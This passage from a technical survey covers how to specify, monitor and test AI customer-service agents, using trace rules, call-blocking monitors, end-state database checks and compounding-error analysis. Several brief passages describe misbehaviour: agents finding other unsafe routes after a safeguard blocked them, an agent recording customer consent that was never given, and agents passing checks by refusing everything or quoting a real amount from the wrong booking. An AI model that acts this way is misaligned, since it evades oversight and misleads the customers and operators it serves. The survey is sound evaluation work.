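A single run can satisfy or violate the reading rule, so acceptability in this sense is a property of traces. But people often use "robustness" to mean invariance, which requires that rewording a request not change the result. Checking invariance requires comparing two runs.

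For example, suppose the airline lets its agent settle certain complaints with either a refund or a voucher, and the agent gives refunds to customers who write formal English and vouchers to everyone else. Each run obeys the rules, so the pattern is visible only when runs are compared. A rule against such a pattern is what Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of traces, so it applies to the system as a whole. Their examples come mostly from computer security. One is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with a high clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. The system may then produce a given trace only if it can also produce one without those commands that looks the same to the low-clearance users.

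Testers need different methods for the two requirements. One run is enough to prove that an agent can act unacceptably, and a monitor can check for such runs in daily use. Testing invariance requires runs that differ only in the perturbation, which ordinary customer records rarely contain. Because the agent chooses its words and actions partly at random, one such pair proves little, so the tester has to repeat both versions and compare frequencies, such as 70 refunds in 100 formal requests against 40 in 100 informal ones.

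As with stability and robustness for classifiers, an agent can act acceptably under every rewording without being invariant, and vice versa. But where the rules allow only one result, such as one specific booking and refund amount, an agent that acts acceptably under every rewording also produces the same result every time. Invariance is therefore an extra requirement only where the rules allow more than one result.

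Some testers avoid writing rules by recording one correct run and checking how closely other runs resemble it. This method can accept bad runs and reject good ones. The violating run above differs from the correct one only in the order of two actions. A run in which the agent also answers three questions about baggage differs more but is acceptable, so no similarity threshold separates good runs from bad ones. A perturbation can also make the recorded run wrong. If the reservation shows that the passenger has already flown, repeating the recorded actions means making a forbidden cancellation, whereas a rule that mentions the flown status still gives the right verdict.

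### Scoring runs and blocking actions

Once a checker exists, a developer can use it to score finished runs or to stop an agent in the middle of one. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, do both, with rules that can refer to tool names, arguments and results. Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

They tested seven models on 12 types of workflow that needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools performed simple arithmetic, so every task had a known answer. Following the procedure and getting the answer right were quite different abilities. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94 percent of tasks correctly with an average compliance of 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B had an average compliance of 0.87 but answered only 43 percent correctly. All seven models did worst on the overall order of calls.

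The score has two weaknesses as a measure of acceptability. First, Elkoussy and Perez derive each task's rules from one reference run, including the order and number of its calls, so some violations may be harmless variations. Second, a weighted average can stay high despite a serious failure. If the reading rule carries 2 of 20 points, an agent that cancels bookings without reading them can still score 0.9. The template for whole runs requires a yes-or-no judgment of each run, so using it means deciding which rules an agent must never break.

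A graded score is useful as a training signal because it rewards partial progress. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that was half compliance, one quarter correctness and one quarter similarity to the reference run. The model's share of correct answers rose from 13 to 57 percent, its compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its tool calls per task fell from 50 to about 9. Because the reward combined three measures, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from rewarding compliance with the rules.

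ContrAgent, the system of Xiao and colleagues, uses contracts that pair an assumption about the environment with a guarantee the agent must meet if the assumption holds. For instance, if the policy service returns valid authorization data, the agent must issue refunds only within the authorized limit. Like the perturbation set Δ, the assumption helps determine which disturbances the agent has to withstand. This can make an agent look more robust than it is. For example, if a contract assumes that every lookup succeeds, nothing the agent does after a timeout counts as a violation.

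The main live test covered seven customer service domains with 40 tasks each, some permitted by the rules and some forbidden. Without a safeguard, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91 percent of the permitted tasks and correctly left only 32 percent of the forbidden ones undone. Putting the rules in its prompt changed these figures to 64 and 94 percent, and a second model that judged every call changed them to 24 and 98 percent. With ContrAgent, they were 90 and 98 percent. But the benchmark supplies its rules in a structured form, so this test is weak evidence of how well anyone can translate an ordinary policy document.

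Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, adds a plan, which the agent writes in a small programming language before it acts. A program verifier checks whether every possible path through the plan obeys the rules. A monitor then checks each call during the run, and if it blocks one, the agent uses the plan to see how to continue. Checking the plan in advance helps with obligations that no monitor can enforce at a single step, such as reading a file back after writing it.

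He et al. ran four models on 207 tasks and found no violations with Soteria, while no alternative kept more than 93 percent of runs free of violations. Soteria's monitor blocks exactly the calls that would count as violations, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, verified plans alone left 12 violations, and adding the monitor brought the number to zero.

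With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 percent of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56 percent under the best alternative. The cost per task rose from $0.32 without safeguards to $0.80. On longer tasks with files and documents, Opus completed fewer tasks in total with Soteria (19 percent) than without safeguards (30 percent), but it completed more of them without a violation (19 percent compared with 12 percent).

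Blocking can also do harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and highlights one in which a safeguard stopped 94 percent of unsafe actions. Agents in that study still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. Elkoussy and Perez saw compliance improve for five of seven models when a blocked call produced a warning and the agent could insist on making the call. When repeated violations ended the run, four of the seven did worse than in any other setting. ContrAgent's messages tell the agent which step is missing, and Soteria's plans do so in more detail. The tests differ too much for a firm comparison, but they suggest that blocking works best if the agent learns what to do instead.

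### Abstentions and tolerated failure rates

As with k-turn robustness, an agent that refuses every request passes both airline rules, so a specification also has to define when refusing is acceptable. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a behavior contract under which the acceptable outcomes are valid resolutions, qualified abstentions and escalations, with no fixed sequence of tool calls. The agent abstains when it lacks evidence, escalates when an accountable person should decide, and asks for clarification when the request is ambiguous.

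Suppose the check for flown flights times out. An agent that treats the missing answer as "not flown" and cancels has violated the contract. An agent complies if it says it could not check the flights or passes the case to a colleague. If the check succeeds and the customer is entitled to a refund, the agent may no longer abstain. The contract can therefore be used to judge the agent under a perturbation that would make any fixed expected result wrong. Song offers worked examples but no controlled experiment, so it remains unknown whether such contracts improve agents in practice.

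A probabilistic specification allows occasional violations, for example by requiring that a run violate φ with probability below 0.01. This is the earlier template, where the tolerance is 0.01 and the acceptable set is the runs that satisfy φ.

A limit on the probability of violation guarantees less when it applies to each rule separately than when it applies to all of them together. For the airline tasks, He and colleagues needed 24 formulas. If each has a violation probability of up to 1 percent, the guaranteed probability of a run without any violation is only 76 percent, because in the worst case no run violates more than one formula. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of bound, which does not require failures to be independent, to combine contracts for different parts of a system.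 It leaves open how to estimate the individual probabilities from runs that are not independent samples from one stable distribution. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 used temporal logic and only one used a probabilistic formalism.

### Who writes the rules

Someone has to translate the airline's policy into formulas, and mistakes in the translation affect every verdict. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models translated only 25 to 34 percent of descriptions correctly into a formal planning language. Kamath and colleagues, however, report that leading models can translate policies into their own, simpler rule language. For ContrAgent and Soteria, a model drafts the formulas and people check them. This took He and colleagues a few hours per benchmark, which is little effort for rules that cover every task in a domain. But they also corrected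 wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results, so the first check had not been enough.

Software can find some mistakes in a specification, such as contradictory rules, by searching for a trace that satisfies every rule. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) reports that this search is PSPACE-complete in general but NP-complete, and so probably easier, for traces of limited length. The search cannot reveal a missing rule. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, their contracts caught 75 percent. Perfect detection of the most influential fact would have raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the rules.

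Rules can also be too strict to be useful. In another test by Xiao and colleagues, there was no task that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Leaving out just the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn raised the share of tasks that met this standard to between 19 and 59 percent, depending on the domain. Song's answer to disputes of this kind is to have the business owner approve the intended behavior and an engineer maintain the tests for it.

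### Messages, tone and truth

An automaton needs true-or-false facts, which are easier to extract from tool calls than from messages because tool calls have names and arguments. If the airline requires the customer's consent before a cancellation, a pattern that searches for "yes" also matches "yes, but only for my daughter". In one of their tests, Xiao and colleagues kept only the 37 rules that they could check from tool names, arguments and order. Kamath and colleagues also let rules query the database, for example to check that an order belongs to the customer whose identity the agent confirmed. A developer could also make the agent record consent through a tool call, but then the agent might record consent that the customer never gave.

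Another solution is to let a language model decide whether a message expresses consent. The temporal logic stays exact, but its result is only as reliable as the model's classification of the message. The oracle problem remains, but it is smaller because the model only has to answer one narrow question about the conversation instead of judging all of it.

Tone requires the same approach because rules built from "always" and "until" can't define politeness. Song's contracts therefore combine coded checks with a model that grades against a rubric, and a run must pass both. If a grader reaches no conclusion, the run counts as a failure under safety and abstention rules but is excluded from the count under quality rules.

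Logic can check whether an answer has a source, which is one aspect of truth. Elkoussy and Perez require that every name, file path and number in the final answer appear in some tool result. On questions about software code, 21 percent of answers met this condition, but a language model that read the full records considered only 6 percent properly supported. An answer with no names, file paths or numbers, such as a refusal, passes automatically. An airline agent could also pass by quoting a real amount from the wrong reservation. Soteria's rules exclude this mistake by tracing the refund amount to a lookup of the same reservation, but they cannot verify whether the airline's record is correct.

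Temporal logic cannot express rates either, but for a different reason. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on mean response time over all executions, which no single trace can satisfy or violate. The same is true of the claim that an agent breaks the reading rule in fewer than 1 percent of runs. The formula classifies each run, and the tester has to estimate the rate from many runs.

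## Judging only the end state

A tester who judges only the end state needs no rules about the order of steps. After the run, a program checks the airline's database for the canceled booking, the correct refund and any changes that should not be there.

Let s₀ be the database before the run and s_T the database when the run stops. A verifier v takes both and returns 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is not. The acceptable set from the earlier template then becomes

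A = {w : v(s₀, s_T) = 1}.

This set contains every run that ends correctly, however the agent words its messages and orders its actions. These runs are too numerous to list, but one short program can accept them all. The program takes very little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same run.

### The case for ignoring the path

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) advises against tests that prescribe a sequence of tool calls. The company's engineers found such tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. An agent that tells a customer their flight is booked passes only if the reservation exists in the database.

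Judging the end state also avoids two weaknesses of the other definitions. An agent that corrects its own mistake can still pass, and one that refuses every request fails whenever the customer is entitled to a refund.

The same check can work even when a conversation moves from text to speech. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 customer service tasks from τ²-bench, 50 of them about flights, into spoken conversations. It kept the tasks' databases and target states, but needed a language model to check what the agent had told the customer. GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the tasks in text. Three voice systems completed 31 to 51 percent when callers spoke clearly with American accents, and 26 to 38 percent with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. The gap between text and speech partly reflects the different models. But the same three systems handled both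 kinds of call, so their decline shows the effect of the harder conditions. A tester could have learned little by comparing wording, because a spoken conversation full of interruptions hardly resembles a typed one.

### Comparing the database with a target

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced this kind of check for conversations between an agent and a simulated customer. Each task has one target state for the database, and the customer's instructions and the company's rules together leave only that result open. When the conversation ends, a program computes

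r = r_state × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the target, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, such as the refund amount. Because the score is a product, an agent that gets either part wrong fails the task. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run. For example, an agent might pass even though it cancelled a booking without first asking the customer to confirm.

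Agents have improved greatly on these tasks since 2024. According to Sierra, the company that created the benchmark, frontier models now routinely complete more than 80 percent of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in 2026, adds banking tasks in which the agent must search 698 company documents, though success still depends on the updates to the database. The best model at the time completed about 25 percent of these tasks.

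Some of the banking tasks are harder because the agent ends with the wrong database if it skips a step or takes one out of order. The end state can therefore contain evidence about the path the agent took. The more history the state includes, such as a record of past identity checks, the less an outcome-based definition differs from a trajectory specification. But the verifier then needs a rule about the order of steps, which judging only the end state was supposed to make unnecessary.

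### Catching unwanted changes

A verifier can be too lenient if it checks only for the result that the customer requested. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes validators of this kind and acknowledges that an agent passes even if it also creates a second record or changes something unrelated to the task. An airline agent that refunded the customer twice could also pass such a check.

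One remedy is to compare the database before and after the run. *Agent-Diff* (2026) lists all added, deleted and modified rows and compares them with the changes the task requires. A second refund would appear as an unexpected row.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, use hashes for the same purpose in a test environment called Thinkingbox. A hash is a short string that a program computes from data. Identical databases have identical hashes, and different databases almost never do, so comparing the hashes of the final and target databases is enough to detect a discrepancy anywhere in the data. If the hashes differ, the program reports which fields are wrong, missing or extra.

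This strictness limits which tasks can be included. Each Thinkingbox task has exactly one target state, and Li and colleagues excluded tasks with several defensible solutions. If an airline lets its agent settle a complaint with either a refund or a voucher, the complaint doesn't fit this format. A verifier could accept a list of target states instead, but someone would have to foresee them all.

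### What Thinkingbox measured

A Thinkingbox task consists of an initial database, a user's goal, a set of tools, a simulated user and a list of hidden checks c₁, …, c_m. Each check returns 0 or 1, and the verdict is their product, so the run passes only if every check returns 1. The simulated user opens with a fixed request and gives more facts when the agent asks for them. It always cooperates and never changes its goal, so it is easier to deal with than many real customers.

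The benchmark has 507 tasks in five areas: retail, travel, car insurance, IT support at a bank, and IT and personnel support at a consulting firm. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall success rate at 66.5 percent, though it succeeded in all 20 attempts on fewer than half of the tasks. GPT-5.4 was close behind at 65.4 percent. In travel, the area most like the airline example, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 68 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 50 percent.

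Failed runs show why the database is worth checking. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 81 percent, the agent called a tool that changes data and then ended the conversation normally. In 67 percent, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. A tester relying on these signs would have counted these runs as successes.

The database comparison found a wrong value in 78 percent of the failed runs, a missing change in 25 percent and an unwanted extra change in 43 percent. These groups overlap, because a run that updates the wrong record may also fail to update the right one. A verifier that ignored extra changes could therefore still have caught some of the 43 percent through their other errors.

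An automatic verdict is also useful for training, which requires judging many thousands of runs. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on tasks separate from the benchmark, rewarding only runs that passed every check. Its success rate on the benchmark rose from 52 to 61 percent.

Building a working copy of a company's database for such tests takes considerable effort. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) instead has a language model read the record of the run and infer what the database would contain. A model acting as judge then compares this with the intended result. This saves engineering work but is less certain than a deterministic check, because either model can make a mistake.

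### Different paths to the same end state

An end-state verifier makes it easy to test whether an agent can handle reworded requests. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, defines a task as a tuple

(d, S₀, 𝒯, v),

where d is a description in ordinary language, S₀ the initial state, 𝒯 the set of tools and v the verifier. If the agent's actions lead to the final state S_f, the run succeeds when v(S_f, S₀) = 1. The verifier needs the initial state as well as the final one, because only a comparison can show whether the agent made a change or found it already there.

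Gupta combines this with metamorphic testing, an established method for testing programs whose correct output is hard to determine. As *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the tester runs the program on several related inputs and checks whether the results relate to each other as expected. For example, replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a program classifies a sentence as positive or negative.

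For agents, the relation concerns end states instead of text. Gupta's action metamorphic relation is a pair (φ, ψ), where φ changes the task description and ψ specifies how the end state should change in response. If φ only rewords the request, ψ is usually the identity, so the two end states should be equivalent.

Suppose an airline customer has two refundable bookings, R17 for May 12 and R22 for June 3.

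| | Original request | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "Cancel reservation R17 and refund my card." | "I can't fly on May 12 after all. Please cancel that trip and put the money back on my card." |
| Agent's actions | Ask for the user ID, look up the customer, read R17, cancel R17, refund $240, report | Ask for the email address, look up the customer, read R22, read R17, ask for confirmation, cancel R17, refund $240, report |
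| Steps | 6 | 8 |
| End state | R17 canceled, $240 refunded to the card, R22 unchanged | R17 canceled, $240 refunded to the card, R22 unchanged |

The agent takes different actions in the two runs, but the relation holds because the end states agree. If the agent canceled R22 only after the reworded request, the end states would differ. The tester would know that at least one run was wrong, even without having written down which booking the agent should cancel. If the agent canceled R22 in both runs, the tester could not detect the error by comparing end states.

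Gupta writes the identity case as

v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀),

where S′_f is the end state after the reworded request. This equation compares verdicts, so it also holds when both runs fail. For robustness, both verdicts have to be 1. Gupta's experiments avoid the problem by reporting how many runs pass. Every task already has a verifier, so the relation's practical value there is that one verifier can serve many versions of a request.

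The main experiment used three levels of perturbation. The lightest left the request unchanged, the next replaced words with synonyms and changed date formats or the order of constraints, and the heaviest added paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9 percent for unchanged requests to 88.1 percent at the heaviest level, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0 to 88.8 percent.

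Each of these percentages is based on 160 runs, half of them with simulated tool faults, so Gemini's successes fell from 155 to 141. The runs covered only 20 tasks, and two agent designs each attempted every task twice with faults and twice without. That makes eight runs per task at each level, so the whole decline could have come from two tasks that the rewording made impossible. Both models are also far behind current ones, but noise consistently lowered success in more recent tests too, on the two benchmarks in *AgentPerturb* (2026).

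### How far performance may fall

The verdicts from many runs give a success rate, and a definition of robustness can limit how far that rate may fall under perturbation. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition with three parameters, δ, ε and β. It measures performance by J(π), the expected total reward of an agent with policy π, with later rewards discounted. If the only reward is 1 for a correct end state, and the discount is ignored, J(π) is the probability of success.

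Let ξ be one perturbation and π^ξ the policy after that perturbation. The tester draws ξ at random from a distribution ν over perturbations of size at most δ. Let J̄ be the average of J(π^ξ) over this distribution. The policy is (δ, ε, β)-robust if

Pr(J(π^ξ) ≥ J̄ − ε) ≥ 1 − β.

δ limits the size of the perturbations, ε is the drop in performance the tester tolerates, and β is the highest permitted probability of a larger drop. Suppose the average success rate under perturbation is 80 percent, with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1. The success rate must then be at least 75 percent under perturbations that together have at least a 90 percent probability of occurring, but it could be much lower under the rest.

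The uniform version requires J(π^ξ) to be at least J̄ − ε for every perturbation of size at most δ, which protects against rare but disastrous perturbations. Wang and colleagues consider this too restrictive in practice, and a tester cannot establish it by sampling.

Here the parameter β limits the share of perturbations under which the agent's average performance is too low, whereas in the earlier template it limited the share of failed runs under each perturbation. The definition limits only the decline in performance, so an agent that often fails can still meet it.

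The definition also measures the drop from J̄, the average performance *with* perturbations, instead of from J(π), the performance of the undisturbed agent. If every permitted perturbation reduced the success rate from 57 percent to 2 percent, the agent would count as perfectly robust. Replacing J̄ with J(π) would fix this and bring the definition closer to the ordinary idea of maintaining performance.

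The perturbations in the paper are also changes to the model itself, not to the user's request or the tools. Developers often compress a model before deploying it, for instance by pruning, which removes some of its internal connections, or by quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely. The formula could cover reworded requests too, but the tester would need a sensible way to measure how large a rewording is.

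Wang and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld) and shopping tasks in a simulated online shop (WebShop). After ordinary training, the agent completed 57 percent of the WebShop tasks. Pruning 20 percent of the channels in one type of layer reduced this to 2 percent. They then trained another version while adding random noise to the model, with less noise where the model was more sensitive. That version completed 60 percent of the tasks when unmodified and 12 percent after the same pruning. With 6-bit quantization, it completed 56 percent, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary version.

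These results show that the training method helped, but not that either agent meets the definition for particular values of δ, ε and β. The paper reports average success rates and the share of the undisturbed agent's performance that remains, which is the more informative comparison.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, repeated cautious updates lead to a policy that meets the definition. One condition is that the variance of the initial policy's performance is below ε²β/16 outside a set of perturbations with a probability of at most β/2. The probability of a drop larger than ε is then at most β/2 + β/4, by Chebyshev's inequality and the paper's limit on how far the excluded perturbations can shift the average. The initial policy therefore already meets the definition, so the theorem is about keeping an agent robust during training and does not show how to make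 a fragile one robust.

### Where there is an end state to check

End-state checks suit tasks whose purpose is to change something a program can inspect. Bookings, refunds, insurance claims and access rights all leave records, and a program can run tests on finished code. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to existing software, a solution must make the failing tests pass without breaking those that passed before, so the check covers unwanted effects as well as the intended one.

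Checking only the end state misses wrong answers to questions. If a customer asks how much baggage they may take, the airline's database is the same whether the agent's answer is true or false. The output factor in τ-bench handles simple cases by looking for required information in the agent's messages. In 30 Thinkingbox tasks, a language model also checks the final reply, for example to make sure that the agent has not disclosed confidential information. The other 477 tasks have no such check, so an agent can refund the right amount, tell the customer the wrong amount and still pass.

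Some tasks have a definite right answer but no end state that contains it. *Divergent Paths* (2026) contrasts τ²-bench with AgentClinic, in which an agent gathers medical information and then writes a diagnosis. A tester can compare the diagnosis with a reference, but the result depends on both the evidence the agent collected and the final text. When the researchers resampled the diagnosis from the same evidence, weaker agents were sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

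Advice, research reports and creative writing may have no single reference. Anthropic points out that experts can disagree about whether a report is comprehensive, and that the correct answer can change when the source material changes. The value of advice may also depend on what the person does weeks later, which isn't in any record of the conversation.

Long conversations are hard to judge by their end state, even when they end in a database change. An airline's agent may refund the right amount after forty turns in which the customer had to give their user ID five times. Anthropic's engineers therefore suggest checking whether a customer service agent resolved the request, took fewer than ten turns, and used an appropriate tone. A program can check the resolution in the database and count the turns in the transcript, but a language model or a person must judge the tone.

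## Do small deviations compound?

An airline agent that handles short requests well may still fail on long ones, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake and an early mistake can spoil later steps. A developer who knows the error rate for single steps may want to predict either how likely the agent is to have made a mistake after fifty steps or how far the run will have moved from where it should be. These predictions require different calculations.

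### Probability of failure and size of deviation

Suppose every step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what came before, and the agent cannot repair a mistake. It then gets through t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. Setting pᵗ equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the number of steps over which the agent can maintain that rate:

t = ln(s) / ln(p).

At a success rate of 50 percent, the horizon is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) find this formula encouraging because an improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent, which looks minor on a test of single steps, makes tasks ten times as long feasible. The horizon is much shorter if the required success rate is higher. With p = 0.999, it is about 105 steps for a 90 percent success rate and only 10 for 99 percent.

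This p is an average from ordinary test runs, so it gives no guarantee against an adversary, unlike the worst-case p in the certified product bound for dialogues.

The size of a deviation follows a different rule. Let eₜ be the deviation after t steps, such as the error in a refund that the agent is calculating piece by piece. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor L and adds a new error ε:

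eₜ₊₁ = L × eₜ + ε.

The agent partly corrects earlier errors if L is below 1, carries them forward unchanged if L is 1, and amplifies them if L is above 1. Starting from zero, the deviation after t steps is ε(1 − Lᵗ)/(1 − L), or εt when L is 1. The table uses ε = 0.01 and, for comparison, a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step.

| Steps | Chance of at least one mistake | Deviation if L = 0.9 | Deviation if L = 1 | Deviation if L = 1.1 |
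|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.64 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

With L = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 0.1, however long the run lasts. An agent that will almost certainly make a mistake at some point can therefore still finish close to where it should be.

The acceptable set determines which quantity matters. If a rule forbids the agent from cancelling a reservation before reading it, a single violation fails the whole trajectory, and pᵗ is the right calculation. If the tester checks only the end state, the agent has time to repair its mistakes, and the result depends on whether it does.

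### What happens after the first mistake

The best-known result on compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the expected damage from the program's mistakes can grow with the square of the run's length.

Suppose an agent copies a human airline employee. In the situations that the employee gets into, the agent chooses a wrong action with an average probability of ε. Over T steps, the chance of at least one wrong action is at most Tε. After that, the agent may be in a situation that the employee never got into, for example with another customer's booking open, and its training examples don't show how to get out. In the worst case, all its remaining actions are wrong too, and there are at most T of them. The expected number of wrong actions is therefore at most

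Tε × T = εT².

For ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is 25 wrong actions, compared with 0.5 for an agent that recovers immediately after each mistake. A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described a remedy in which the agent acts on its own, the expert labels the correct action in the situations the agent gets into, and the agent also trains on these examples. If the agent learns to act well in those situations and single mistakes have limited consequences, the expected damage grows only in proportion to T.

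Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models get worse after making mistakes. They chose a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At every turn, it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

In the main test, the models answered without first reasoning in writing. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, 86 percent of the runs would still have been free of mistakes at that point.

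To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, and larger models were no more resistant than small ones. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect they call self-conditioning.

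Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering resisted the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training that rewards correct results may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. They also suggest that the model may work out each new turn more independently because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

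All these models date from 2025 or slightly earlier, and current ones are far more capable. The reasoning version of the injected-error test covered only Qwen3 models, so it is unclear how well the finding applies to today's agents. An airline agent also cannot ignore its history, which contains the customer's identity and a record of what the agent has already canceled.

Self-conditioning can't explain why the share of flawless runs falls, because a flawless run has no mistakes in its history to condition on. The fall must have another cause, such as longer context or harder sequences of numbers. Self-conditioning affects how many more mistakes follow the first one. Similarly, in the imitation learning bound, accuracy on the expert's own path limits the chance of a first mistake, and behavior away from that path determines how much that mistake adds to the total error.

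Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could perform in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, and Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 432. If GPT-5 was equally likely to make a mistake at each addition, it made about one mistake per 10,000 additions.

### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, an organization that evaluates AI capabilities, measures horizons in human working time instead of steps. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software tasks and plots a model's success rate against that time. The model's horizon is the task length at which the rate is 50 percent. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports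 that public models are still improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and that their capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent.

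*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation for METR's first results, in which an agent has a constant hazard of failure for each minute that a human would need to do the task. The agent's 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work would have a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

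Under this explanation, the 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

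However, human minutes may be a poor substitute for steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly became harder for AI as the time humans needed rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty increased steadily with the logarithm of human time. The small change between 2 and 30 minutes is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard per human minute, which would give a 30-minute task fifteen times as many chances to fail as a 2-minute one.

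Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the explanation in February 2026. The new evidence came from fitting a Weibull curve, which gives the success rate at task length t as

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

Here λ sets the time scale and κ determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard falls if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The estimates of κ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord found it convincing that κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

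The shape of the curve matters most to developers who need high reliability. For a model with a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours, a constant hazard implies a 99 percent horizon of about 21 minutes. With κ = 0.6, the 99 percent horizon is under 90 seconds. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but predicts a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows the 99 percent horizons with any confidence.

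### Falling hazards and mixed tasks

The hazard estimated from a success curve can fall over time even if it stays constant on every task. For example, suppose the hazard is always 1 percent per minute on half of all tasks and 10 percent on the other half. The average hazard in the first minute is 5.5 percent. After 20 minutes, it is only about 2.2 percent among the runs that have not yet failed, because most of these are on the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025.

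*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the problem is general. METR's curves compare tasks of different lengths, whereas a claim about compounding concerns different points in one task. Zhao lets difficulty vary between tasks and works out which hazards could have produced a given curve. Tasks with constant hazards can exactly produce any log-logistic curve with a slope of at most 1, and so can tasks with rising hazards. No amount of data of the same kind would distinguish these explanations.

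Running the same task several times can help. In Zhao's model, the success probability for task i is

exp(−Zᵢ × (t/λ)^κ),

where Zᵢ is the difficulty of the task and κ now describes the hazard within it. Two independent runs both succeed with the square of this probability, which doubles the exponent. Multiplying the task length by 2^(1/κ) doubles the exponent too. Averaged over tasks, the probability that two runs of length t both succeed is therefore

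S(2^(1/κ) × t).

If the hazard is constant (κ = 1), succeeding twice at a given length is as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long. The equivalent task is 1.41 times as long when κ = 2 and 4 times as long when κ = 0.5. A tester can therefore estimate κ by comparing the success-rate curve for single runs with the curve for pairs of runs.

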